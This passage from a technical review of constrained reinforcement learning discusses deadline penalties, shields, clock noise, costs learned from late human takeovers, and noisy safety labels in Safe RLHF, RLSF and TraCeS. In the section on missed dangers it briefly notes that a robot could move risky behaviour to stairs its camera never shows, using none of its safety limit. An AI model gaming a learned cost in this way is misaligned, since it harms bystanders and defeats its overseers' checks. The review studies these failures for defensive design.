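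No method was consistently best, and results varied a lot between runs. Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting of the current-error update, so these results show little about how well it can work after tuning. The ordinary update looks better for staying near a stated limit, but a method that meets a limit on average can still break it in an individual run. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should therefore train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

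### When a late result is worth nothing

Some deadlines can be built into the reward without a separate penalty or multiplier. In *A Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Framework for Hard Latency Constrained Resource Scheduling* (Zhang, Liu and Wang, 2025), a base station sends data to users and drops any packet that misses its deadline. The agent earns reward only for packets that arrive in time, so the designer doesn't have to choose how much weight to give lateness relative to reward.

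Zhang and colleagues compared this with a version that maximised average throughput under an explicit limit on packet loss. After 130 rounds of training, the constrained version had neither converged nor met its limit. The unconstrained version lost fewer packets and delivered more data on time. The two also had different rewards, so the constraint may not be the only cause of the gap, and longer training might have narrowed it.

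The simpler reward is sparse because a large packet takes several time slots to send and the agent earns nothing until it is complete. Zhang and colleagues reused old experience and older policies to speed up learning. Their reward suits a video frame that is useless if it arrives late, but it would undervalue a parcel that the recipient still wants after the deadline.

### Software updates with millisecond deadlines

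Li and colleagues simulated a wireless network that combines a penalty, a limit and a rule that blocks late actions. The network sends the information a task needs instead of reproducing every bit, and software on each user's device reconstructs the content. Every 10 milliseconds, the agent chooses one type of update for that software and which of 8 or 16 users will receive it.

| Update | Total time | Average quality gain | Computing penalty | Against a 6 ms deadline |
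|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 8.4 ms | 0.028 | 2.7 | 2.4 ms late |
| Feature refinement | 5.0 ms | 0.019 | 1.6 | 1.0 ms early |
| Restoring a stored model | 3.1 ms | 0.014 | 0.9 | 2.9 ms early |
| Light adaptation | 2.4 ms | 0.011 | 0.7 | 3.6 ms early |
| No update | 0.1 ms | 0 | 0 | 5.9 ms early |

Let $C_i$ be the total time for user $i$ and $D_i$ that user's deadline. The normalised debt is the lateness as a fraction of the deadline, $\delta_i=\max(0,C_i-D_i)/D_i$. The reward is

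$$r=\sum_i w_i\bar U_i-\beta_u\,\chi(u)-\beta_\delta\sum_i\delta_i$$

Here $\bar U_i$ is a running average of a score that mixes measured quality with the human rating, $w_i$ is the user's priority, and $\chi(u)$ is the computing penalty for update $u$. The weights $\beta_u$ and $\beta_\delta$ are fixed.

Two costs stay outside the reward:

$$c^{(1)}=\sum_i b_i\,C_i^{\text{proc}},\qquad c^{(2)}=\sum_i\max(0,\ C_i-D_i)$$

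The first cost is the processing time used, and its average must stay within the time available. Here $b_i$ is 1 if user $i$ receives the update and 0 otherwise. The second cost is the total overshoot in milliseconds, and its limit is zero. Each cost has its own multiplier.

If the agent gives a full retraining to a user with a 6 ms deadline, the debt is $2.4/6=0.4$, and the agent is penalised for the lateness in three ways. The reward falls by $0.4\beta_\delta$. The overshoot cost rises by 2.4, weighted by the current value of $\lambda_2$. $\bar U_i$ also falls, because the simulated oracle that supplies the human ratings penalises late updates.

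Penalizing lateness more than once is harmless if the fixed penalties are small. In the parcel example, the right total penalty is 0.6. If the reward already contains a penalty of 0.2, the multiplier settles at about 0.4. But if the fixed penalty is 0.8, the total stays too high even when the multiplier falls to zero, and the robot never stops for a second parcel.

### The shield does much of the work

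Li and colleagues also added a shield, a program that checks each action before the network carries it out. If the agent proposes a full retraining for users with deadlines of 6 and 12 ms, the shield removes the 6 ms user and lets the 12 ms user's update go ahead. If no user can receive the proposed update in time, the shield tries a lighter one, and eventually sends none.

If the shield predicts every duration correctly, no update is late, so the debt and the overshoot are zero and the multiplier for overshoot never changes. The penalty and the limit matter only when congestion makes an update take longer than the shield predicted.

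The shield can also leave the most impatient users with old software, since a user who receives no update can't receive a late one. Measuring the age of information would reveal this. Alibotaiken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Freshness-Aware Wireless Networking with Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the time since the newest update received was created, so it keeps growing while a user waits, whether or not the network has missed a deadline.

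### What the network experiments found

Li and colleagues compared their constrained agent with three others. One used the same algorithm, PPO, without the multipliers. Another used a deep Q-network to choose among ready-made schedules, and the third chose feasible schedules at random. The constrained agent and plain PPO both converged within about 200 iterations and earned similar rewards, while the other two earned less. In 30 test episodes, the constrained agent met every deadline, and its processing time varied less than plain PPO's.

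The multipliers made resource use steadier but added little or no reward. Similar reward is still a good result for a method that must satisfy extra limits, but it gives a designer no strong reason to prefer a limit to a fixed penalty in this network, especially when a shield already blocks most late updates.

The researchers also removed or changed parts of their method, using eight users and five runs for each version:

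| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No shield | Lowest reward, with less communication and processing |
| Timing penalties moved into the reward | Still converged, but resource use varied more |
| Multipliers frozen at a constant | Policy too restricted |
| Shield tries light updates first | Less reward and less resource use |

The most direct tests of this question are moving the penalties into the reward and freezing the multipliers. Both favour adjustable multipliers, but the result with frozen multipliers depends on the constant chosen, and a smaller one might have restricted the policy less.

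Li and colleagues attribute the poor reward without the shield to the multipliers being unable to prevent aggressive updates on their own. That explanation doesn't fit well with the fall in resource use. Late updates early in training may instead have raised the multiplier on overshoot until the agent avoided most updates. With a limit of zero, as explained below, that multiplier cannot come down again.

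All of these results come from simulation, and the researchers did not vary the oracle's noise, so the results don't show how well either design works with unreliable ratings. The deadlines are also far too short for a live human response. If human reaction time counted towards the total, every action would be late, even the choice to make no update, and the multiplier would grow without bound. A person could still contribute through the running average $\bar U_i$, which can include ratings from earlier frames, but lateness would then have to be measured from when the controller makes its decision.

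### When the network's own reports are late

Li and colleagues assume that feedback travels quickly and reliably, but measurements from a test network suggest that even automatic reports can be slow. In *Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for O-RAN Control under Stochastic Reward Feedback*, Wu, Farooq and colleagues (2026) cut a user's share of the radio capacity to zero, and the data rate dropped only after a delay. In the model they fitted to such measurements, the random part of the delay alone averages 1 to 2.5 seconds.

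The agent divides bandwidth and computing power between users, and lateness affects it only through the reward. Each user adds close to 2 to the reward when comfortably on time and close to 0 when clearly late, with a smooth transition in between. A small penalty discourages the agent from using more capacity than it needs.

A late report can penalize the agent's current action for a missed deadline that an earlier action caused. Wu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict each delay from previous ones, then assigned each reward to the action taken that long before it arrived. They added this correction to three standard algorithms and tested them in simulation with delays based on the measurements. The correction reduced missed latency targets by up to 25% and improved resource efficiency by 12%.

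The correction needs a record of past delays, which a network can keep. It would also be useful with a multiplier, because the agent still has to attribute the cost to the actions that caused it.

### Wrong ratings make penalties heavier

Suppose the robot's extra reward of 0.3 for collecting a second parcel comes entirely from human ratings, while a clock records lateness. If raters press the wrong button 25% of the time, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ halves the average extra reward to 0.15, but the clock's record stays the same. A fixed lateness penalty is then twice as large relative to the human reward, so the break-even penalty falls from 0.6 to 0.3. With a penalty of 0.5, the robot would stop for the second parcel on every trip if the ratings were accurate, but it never stops when they contain these errors.

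A multiplier can correct for this by settling around 0.3 instead of 0.6, so that the robot again stops on one trip in five on average. Stooke and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the best policy under a limit unchanged and multiplies the best $\lambda$ by the same constant. The step size also matters, because halving the rewards doubles each change in $\lambda$ relative to them. When the researchers made rewards ten times larger or smaller, training changed dramatically. It became nearly identical again when they rescaled the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's.

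The multiplier adjusts only the weight of the lateness penalty. In Li and colleagues' reward, the computing penalty has a fixed weight, $\beta_u$. Suppose $\beta_u=0.006$, all the quality gains in the table come from human ratings, and each gain counts once. Full retraining is then the best update for a user with a 12 ms deadline, with a net gain of $0.028-0.0162=0.0118$. If wrong ratings halve the gains, full retraining has a net loss of 0.0022, and restoring a stored model becomes the best choice, with a net gain of 0.0016. Neither update is late, so the multiplier cannot correct this change in the choice of update.

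Their actual score also includes objective measurements. Wrong ratings shrink the human part of the score but not the measured part, so what people want has less influence on the agent relative to the measurements. If the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is known, dividing the human part by $1-2\varepsilon$ before combining the two restores their relative weights.

### Clock errors and a limit of zero

Timing errors cause a different problem, because the cost counts late measurements but gives no credit for early ones. Suppose an update takes exactly as long as its deadline allows, and the clock has normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Half the measurements come out late, and the average measured overshoot is

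$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,n)]=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.4\,\sigma$$

With a standard deviation of 1 ms, that is 0.4 ms of overshoot for an update that is never late. The bias shrinks quickly when there is time to spare:

| True finishing time | Average measured overshoot |
|---|---|
| 3 ms early | 0.0004 ms |
| 2 ms early | 0.008 ms |
| 1 ms early | 0.08 ms |
| Exactly on the deadline | 0.40 ms |
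| 1 ms late | 1.08 ms |

When the limit $d$ is zero, this small bias has a lasting effect. The overshoot cost is never negative, so $\hat J_C-d$ is never negative either. The multiplier therefore can't fall, and every false report of lateness raises it permanently.

Suppose eight users in Li and colleagues' network have 6 ms deadlines and receive feature refinement, which takes 5.0 ms. With clock errors of 1 ms, the measured overshoot, summed over the users, averages about 0.67 ms per frame. At the paper's step size of 0.001, the penalty weight on lateness passes 0.06 after about 90 updates. If each quality gain is counted once and the other penalties are ignored, the agent then earns a higher reward by restoring a stored model instead. This loses about a quarter of the quality gain, even though refinement never missed the deadline.

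Real congestion can produce the same measurements as clock noise, and then the caution is justified. The designer could distinguish the two by timing the same update with several independent clocks. Averaging 25 readings of one update before checking the deadline would cut the bias at the deadline from 0.4 to 0.08 ms. Averaging across different updates would be a mistake, because early ones would hide late ones.

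*Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a signal that counts only violations cannot lower the multiplier, while one that also counts how far the agent is below the limit lets noise from harmless situations affect it. The paper's method moves the stored multiplier gradually towards a target that falls when the agent is below the limit. This would not help with a cost that is never negative and a limit of zero, because the agent never appears to be below the limit.

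Strict cost limits have also caused problems in robot simulations. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) used a cost limit of 0 on tasks where earlier researchers had allowed 25. Training with Lagrangian methods became unstable, and the agents never earned a reasonable reward. The study did not isolate the effect of measurement noise, so the strict limit alone may have caused the failure.

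A small positive limit on average lateness, which Li and colleagues' formulation allows, lets the penalty weight fall again. For the parcel robot, the limit is the lateness the customer tolerates. For a network with clock errors of 1 ms, a limit of 0.4 ms per user would accept updates that finish exactly on time, but also updates that are truly 0.6 ms late in half of all frames, as long as they are at least 3 ms early in the rest. If no update may ever be late, the shield has to enforce that, with a safety margin for errors in its own timing.

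## How are costs learned from people who intervene late or mislabel danger?

People can often recognise danger without being able to write down a rule for it, so designers try to learn the cost from their judgements. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car. Its reward can be its travel time, which is easy to define, but a formula for danger would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and other road users. The formula would also have to account for context. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) points out that leaving the lane is fine for a slow car avoiding a pothole but not for a fast one on a clear road.

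### Blaming the moments before a takeover

A supervisor who takes the controls makes such a judgement. In 2020 Spencer and colleagues proposed a method, later called Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), that learns a cost from takeovers. It treats the states in a short window before each takeover as bad and states where nobody intervened as good, then trains a classifier to tell them apart.

This works only if the supervisor is prompt. Suppose the delivery robot drifts towards a plant, with an error that starts at 0.1 and grows by 0.1 each step. An attentive supervisor who tolerates a total error of 0.5 takes over after the third step. A distracted one who tolerates 2 takes over after the sixth. With a window of two steps, EIL labels steps five and six as bad and the first four as good. The robot learns to avoid hitting the plant, but not to stay on course. A window of ten steps would include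 the start of the drift, but also several steps of good driving before it.

Some supervisors intervene late on purpose. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), an experienced participant described giving the robot time to explore before stepping in, while novices relied on clear signs such as the robot stopping.

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured how much late takeovers harm learning. They trained a simulated humanoid robot with HG-DAgger, a method that copies the expert's actions after each takeover. The expert was a program, so they could control its delay and keep the datasets the same size. The robot's average reward fell from 4,165 with low delay to 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay. A late takeover shows the robot how to recover from a bad position but does little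 to teach it to avoid one.

### Asking how late the takeover was

Zhu and colleagues' own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), uses the supervisor's estimate of the delay. It assumes that a person keeps a rough total of the robot's errors over the last $w$ steps and takes over when the total exceeds a threshold $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t}c^*(s_i,a_i)>\alpha$$

Here $c^*$ is the supervisor's private sense of how bad each action is. A distracted supervisor has a high $\alpha$. Few people could give an exact number for $\alpha$, so supervisors choose one of four levels, either right after the takeover or after all the driving is done.

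| Level | State of the robot at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | It has made a minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown |
| 2 | It has made a serious mistake, such as one that will cause a crash within ten steps |
| 3 | It will crash or leave the road unless the supervisor acts immediately |
| 4 | It has already crashed, or the supervisor can no longer prevent it |

The levels let the method compare clips from different drives. If one clip ended in a takeover at level 3, its errors add up to more than 3. If another clip passed without a takeover while the supervisor's threshold was 2, its errors add up to at most 2, so the first clip must have the higher cost. If the threshold during the second clip was 4, the method makes no comparison, because that clip's errors could add up to as much as 4.

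These comparisons train a cost function with the Bradley–Terry loss from reward modelling, with the costlier clip in place of the preferred one. A second loss adds random noise $\epsilon$ to an expert's action $a^*$ and trains the cost to match the size of the noise:

$$\big(c(s,a^*+\epsilon)-\|\epsilon\|\big)^2$$

Finally, the robot learns to copy the expert wherever it has expert actions, and to choose low-cost actions everywhere. LfDI is imitation learning that also uses the preference loss. It has no task reward and sets no limit on average cost.

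Human supervisors then watched a simulated car on a four-lane highway and took over more than 2,200 times. In the table below, the termination rate is the share of drives that ended in a crash or off the road.

| Method | Termination rate | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 0.34 | 928 |
| LfDI with noisy delay labels | 0.58 | 706 |
| LfDI without extra unsupervised drives | 0.50 | 833 |
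| LfDI without the added-noise loss | 0.99 | 381 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 510 |
| EIL | 1.00 | 130 |

The noisy labels were the delay levels that supervisors were asked to aim for, rather than the levels they reported afterwards. Training on these labels still beat the older methods. But part of LfDI's lead comes from extra data, since it also learned from unsupervised drives in which every crash counted as level 4. HG-DAgger cannot use those drives because they contain no expert actions. The fairer comparison is therefore 0.50 against 0.85. The result without the added-noise loss shows that comparisons between clips were not enough on their own.

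LfDI gained less on other tasks. At a simulated road junction, its termination rate was 0.40, versus 0.45 for HG-DAgger. On the humanoid's high-delay data, it earned a reward of 3,863, versus 3,344 for HG-DAgger and 3,739 for a cost learned from ordinary comparisons. The difference of 124 between LfDI and the cost learned from comparisons is small next to the standard deviations of more than 300.

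The threshold is also only a simple model of a supervisor, though there is some evidence that such models can work. In a study with a real robot, the model in *MILE* (2025) predicted people's takeovers better than a neural network trained on their earlier takeovers.

Other methods learn from what the person does during the takeover. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) trains the robot to prefer the person's movements to the ones it would have made. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) applies each correction to the states the robot would probably have reached next. Neither method has to guess which earlier step was the mistake, but after a late takeover, both would learn mostly how to recover. The second method also assumes that the expert always knows the best action, but in *Q-OIL* the person's action was sometimes only slightly more likely than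 not to be better than the robot's.

### Separate judgements of help and harm

A rater who gives a single preference between two answers from a language model has to combine helpfulness and harm. For example, a clear explanation of how to commit a crime is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked crowdworkers to judge the two separately. The workers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked answers to the same question once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

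The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The other labels train a cost model $C$. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful answer, its loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

where $s$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term puts the two answers in order. The other two place the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero, which rankings alone cannot do. During reinforcement learning, a Lagrange multiplier sets the weight of the cost.

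In 2023, three rounds of training reduced the share of test prompts that received harmful answers from 53.08% with the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. Seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 all gave a worse balance between helpfulness and harmlessness than the multiplier.

The labels were still noisy. Raters agreed 66.53% of the time on safety and 69.00% on helpfulness, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. If the raters' errors are independent, 66.53% agreement implies that each rater flips about 21% of safety labels. The cost model classified 95.62% of test answers correctly in the first round but only 85.88% in the third, by which time researchers had added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

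Limiting the average cost also allows harmless answers to offset harmful ones, because costs can be negative. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 each and one with a cost of 9 have an average cost of zero.

Later researchers disagree about whether to train a cost model on rankings. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that rankings force the model to treat one of two harmless answers as worse, and that they outnumber the safety labels, since six answers give 15 pairs. In its example, the older cost model scored two harmless answers as unsafe, at 0.80 and 0.70, while its own model, trained on absolute labels, scored them 0.05 and 0.35. But the loss above includes two safety terms for every ranking, and two harmless answers can have different costs while both stay below zero. Dai and colleagues had also tried a plain safety classifier as the cost, and it reduced harm much less.

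*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the limit while the language model generates its answer, trading reward against cost without changing the model's weights. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to multimodal models in *Safe RLHF-V*.

Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM, which uses a few checked labels to correct the rest, on noisy safety labels. Its corrections raised Qwen3-8B's score on the FFT safety test from 0.287 to about 0.515. All the competing correction methods they tried also made the trained models safer than no correction did. However, they used the labels as a reward, so the results don't show how the same errors would affect a multiplier.

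### One verdict on a whole trip

Judging every step is slow, so in some methods the evaluator gives a single label to a longer segment of behaviour. In Chirra and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), the evaluator labels a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. The method copies that label to every state in the segment and trains a classifier on these labelled states. A state gets a cost of 1 if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones, and 0 otherwise.

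Suppose the robot passes the reception desk on 100 trips, and on 60 of them it later clips somebody at the lifts. The desk then gets a cost of 1 although nothing happened there. If the labels are correct, an unsafe state never appears in a segment labelled safe, so every mistake is a false alarm. Chirra and colleagues proved that a policy which meets the limit under this learned cost also meets it under the true cost, provided the labels are correct and there is enough feedback to cover every state. With enough labels, a dangerous state still gets a cost of 1 if the evaluator misses the danger at random less than half the time, but it gets a cost of 0 if the evaluator usually misses it.

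On 7 of 11 simulated tasks, RLSF earned roughly 80% or more of the reward of the best run with a known cost. A program supplied all the feedback without errors, and the hardest tasks needed a label for every state. A cost learned with a simple robot was also reused, without new feedback, to train a four-legged robot on the same two tasks. The four-legged robot learned them about as safely as it did with the true cost.

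RLSF needs to know the limit in advance, but TraCeS learns only from whether a trip was acceptable. It predicts the probability that a trip has not yet become unacceptable as a product of one factor per step:

$$\hat P(\text{acceptable})=\prod_t \hat P_t^{\Delta},\qquad \tilde C_t=-\ln\hat P_t^{\Delta}$$

If three steps have factors of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.98, the trip has a 49% chance of being acceptable, and the second step contributes $-\ln0.5\approx0.69$ of the total cost of 0.72. To make at least 90% of trips acceptable, the agent keeps the average total cost per trip below $-\ln0.9\approx0.105$. This limit is stricter than requiring 90% of trips to be acceptable. If 95% of trips are certain to be acceptable and the other 5% each have a 1% chance, about 95% are acceptable overall, but the average cost is 0.23, which exceeds the limit.

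Low and colleagues also ran a test with a human annotator, who marked whether a simulated running robot fell within 150 steps. With 100 labelled trips per training run, the robot stayed upright in 66.7% of test trips with TraCeS and 50.0% with RLSF. Each figure comes from only 30 test trips, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

Let $m$ be the probability that a dangerous trip gets the label "safe", and $f$ the probability that a safe trip gets the label "unsafe". If a share $u$ of trips is truly dangerous, the share with the label "unsafe" is $(1-m)u+f(1-u)$. An agent that keeps this share within a limit $d$ can therefore have a true rate of danger of up to

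$$u=\frac{d-f}{1-m-f}$$

In the delivery example, half of all trips through the lobby force somebody to jump aside, and the manager tolerates this on one trip in ten. The table shows what happens if the robot uses the lobby as often as the labels allow.

| Missed dangers | False alarms | Trips through the lobby | People jumping aside per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20% | 10 |
| 30% | None | 29% | 14.3 |
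| None | 5% | 11% | 5.3 |
| 5% | 5% | 11% | 5.6 |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 0 |

When labelers miss 30% of dangers, about four more people per hundred trips end up in the robot's way. A 5% false alarm rate only makes the robot slower, reducing the average value of a trip from 0.763 to 0.747. Equal rates of missed dangers and false alarms also make this robot too cautious, because safe trips are far more common than dangerous ones and produce most of the wrong labels. With more than 10% false alarms, even a robot that always takes the corridor appears to break the limit, and the multiplier grows without bound.

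A designer who knows both rates can apply a limit of $f+(1-m-f)d$ to the labels instead. With $m=0.3$ and $f=0.05$, that is 11.5%. This adjustment doesn't help if the misses are all in one place. If the camera never shows the stairs, the learned cost there is zero, and the robot can move its risky behaviour to the stairs without using any of its limit.

False alarms can last because an agent that avoids a place collects no evidence that it was safe. If the supervisor misses a danger, the agent keeps visiting the place, which gives the supervisor more chances to notice, but somebody may get hurt first. RLSF can waste those chances because it requests feedback only on trips with enough states that are new to the evaluator. Gupta and Joshi report that false alarms also cause problems in language-model training, where checkers that wrongly rejected good behaviour slowed early learning and lowered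 final performance.

Low and colleagues flipped labels in both directions at the same rate. The table shows the average true cost of the trained policies, which should be at most 25.

| Task | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% | Reward lost at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 | 7% |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 | 8% |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 | 37% |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 | 19% |

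With 20% of labels flipped, even a perfectly safe agent would get acceptable labels on only 80% of its trips, short of the required 90%, so the formula predicts timid behaviour. Rewards did fall on every task, but the average cost also exceeded 25 on three of them, probably because the model got worse at identifying which steps were dangerous. Low and colleagues describe the method as robust to moderate noise, though the cost on Hopper exceeded the limit with only 5% of labels flipped. Costs also varied widely between runs.

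A cost model can underestimate danger even when every label is correct. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) trace this to accidents that set off further accidents, which give a few trips very high costs. Suppose nine trips have costs 1 below the limit and one has a cost 19 above it. The average cost is 1 above the limit. A model that places the bad trip only 2 above the limit still ranks and classifies all ten correctly, but its estimated average is 0.7 below the limit, so the agent has no reason to change its behavior.

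Li and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to predict costs above a margin $\delta$ for unsafe trips, instead of just above zero. For an unsafe trip with a predicted cost of 1, a margin of 2 raises the upward push on that cost from 0.27 to 0.73. They proved that the margin gives unsafe trips higher costs at every stage of training. It doesn't guarantee that the costs are the right size, so too large a margin could make the agent too cautious.

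### The price of a cautious estimate

Because missed dangers do more harm than false alarms, many designers deliberately overestimate costs. *Safety by Design* (2026) assumes the best plausible reward, which encourages exploration, and a pessimistic cost, which limits where the agent can explore. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest of several cost predictions. If five predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $s$, the highest is too high by about $1.16s$ on average. The agent therefore gives up the most reward where the predictions are least reliable. In that paper's tests, the simulated robot with the largest prediction errors also behaved more conservatively.

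Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply caution to language models in two steps. They first train the model under a limit on its average cost plus a safety margin. They then test it on $n$ held-out answers and release it only if an upper bound on its average cost is within the limit:

$$\bar C+t\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}\le\tau$$

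Here $\bar C$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted costs, and $t$ depends on the required confidence. Suppose the mean is −0.1, the standard deviation is 1 and the limit is zero. At 95% confidence, 400 answers give a bound of −0.02, so the model passes. With 100 answers the bound is 0.07, and the method returns no model.

The guarantee applies to the predicted cost, so a harm the raters overlooked doesn't count against the model, however many answers the test uses. Chittepu and colleagues also train their cost model on rankings alone. Rankings don't determine where zero lies on the cost scale, so passing the test doesn't by itself mean that people would call the average answer safe.

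Testing an agent after training cannot prevent harm during training. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) adds a penalty for uncertainty to the predicted cost and proves that the agent stays within its safety budget in every training episode. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) aims for the same protection using only noisy yes-or-no safety judgements. Its method adjusts the size of each training step according to the estimated confidence that the next policy will be safe, and it needs a safe policy to start from.

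Designers rely partly on judgement to decide how much caution to build in. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), a language model writes the cost function as code. For one robot task, the researchers asked for code that flags 10% to 30% of safe examples as unsafe, and they rejected a version as too conservative because it flagged 40%. Chirra and colleagues instead tried to recover some of the reward lost to false alarms in one task by raising RLSF's cost limit. The agent's performance improved, but the safety guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the overestimate of the cost, which a designer cannot measure without knowing the true cost.
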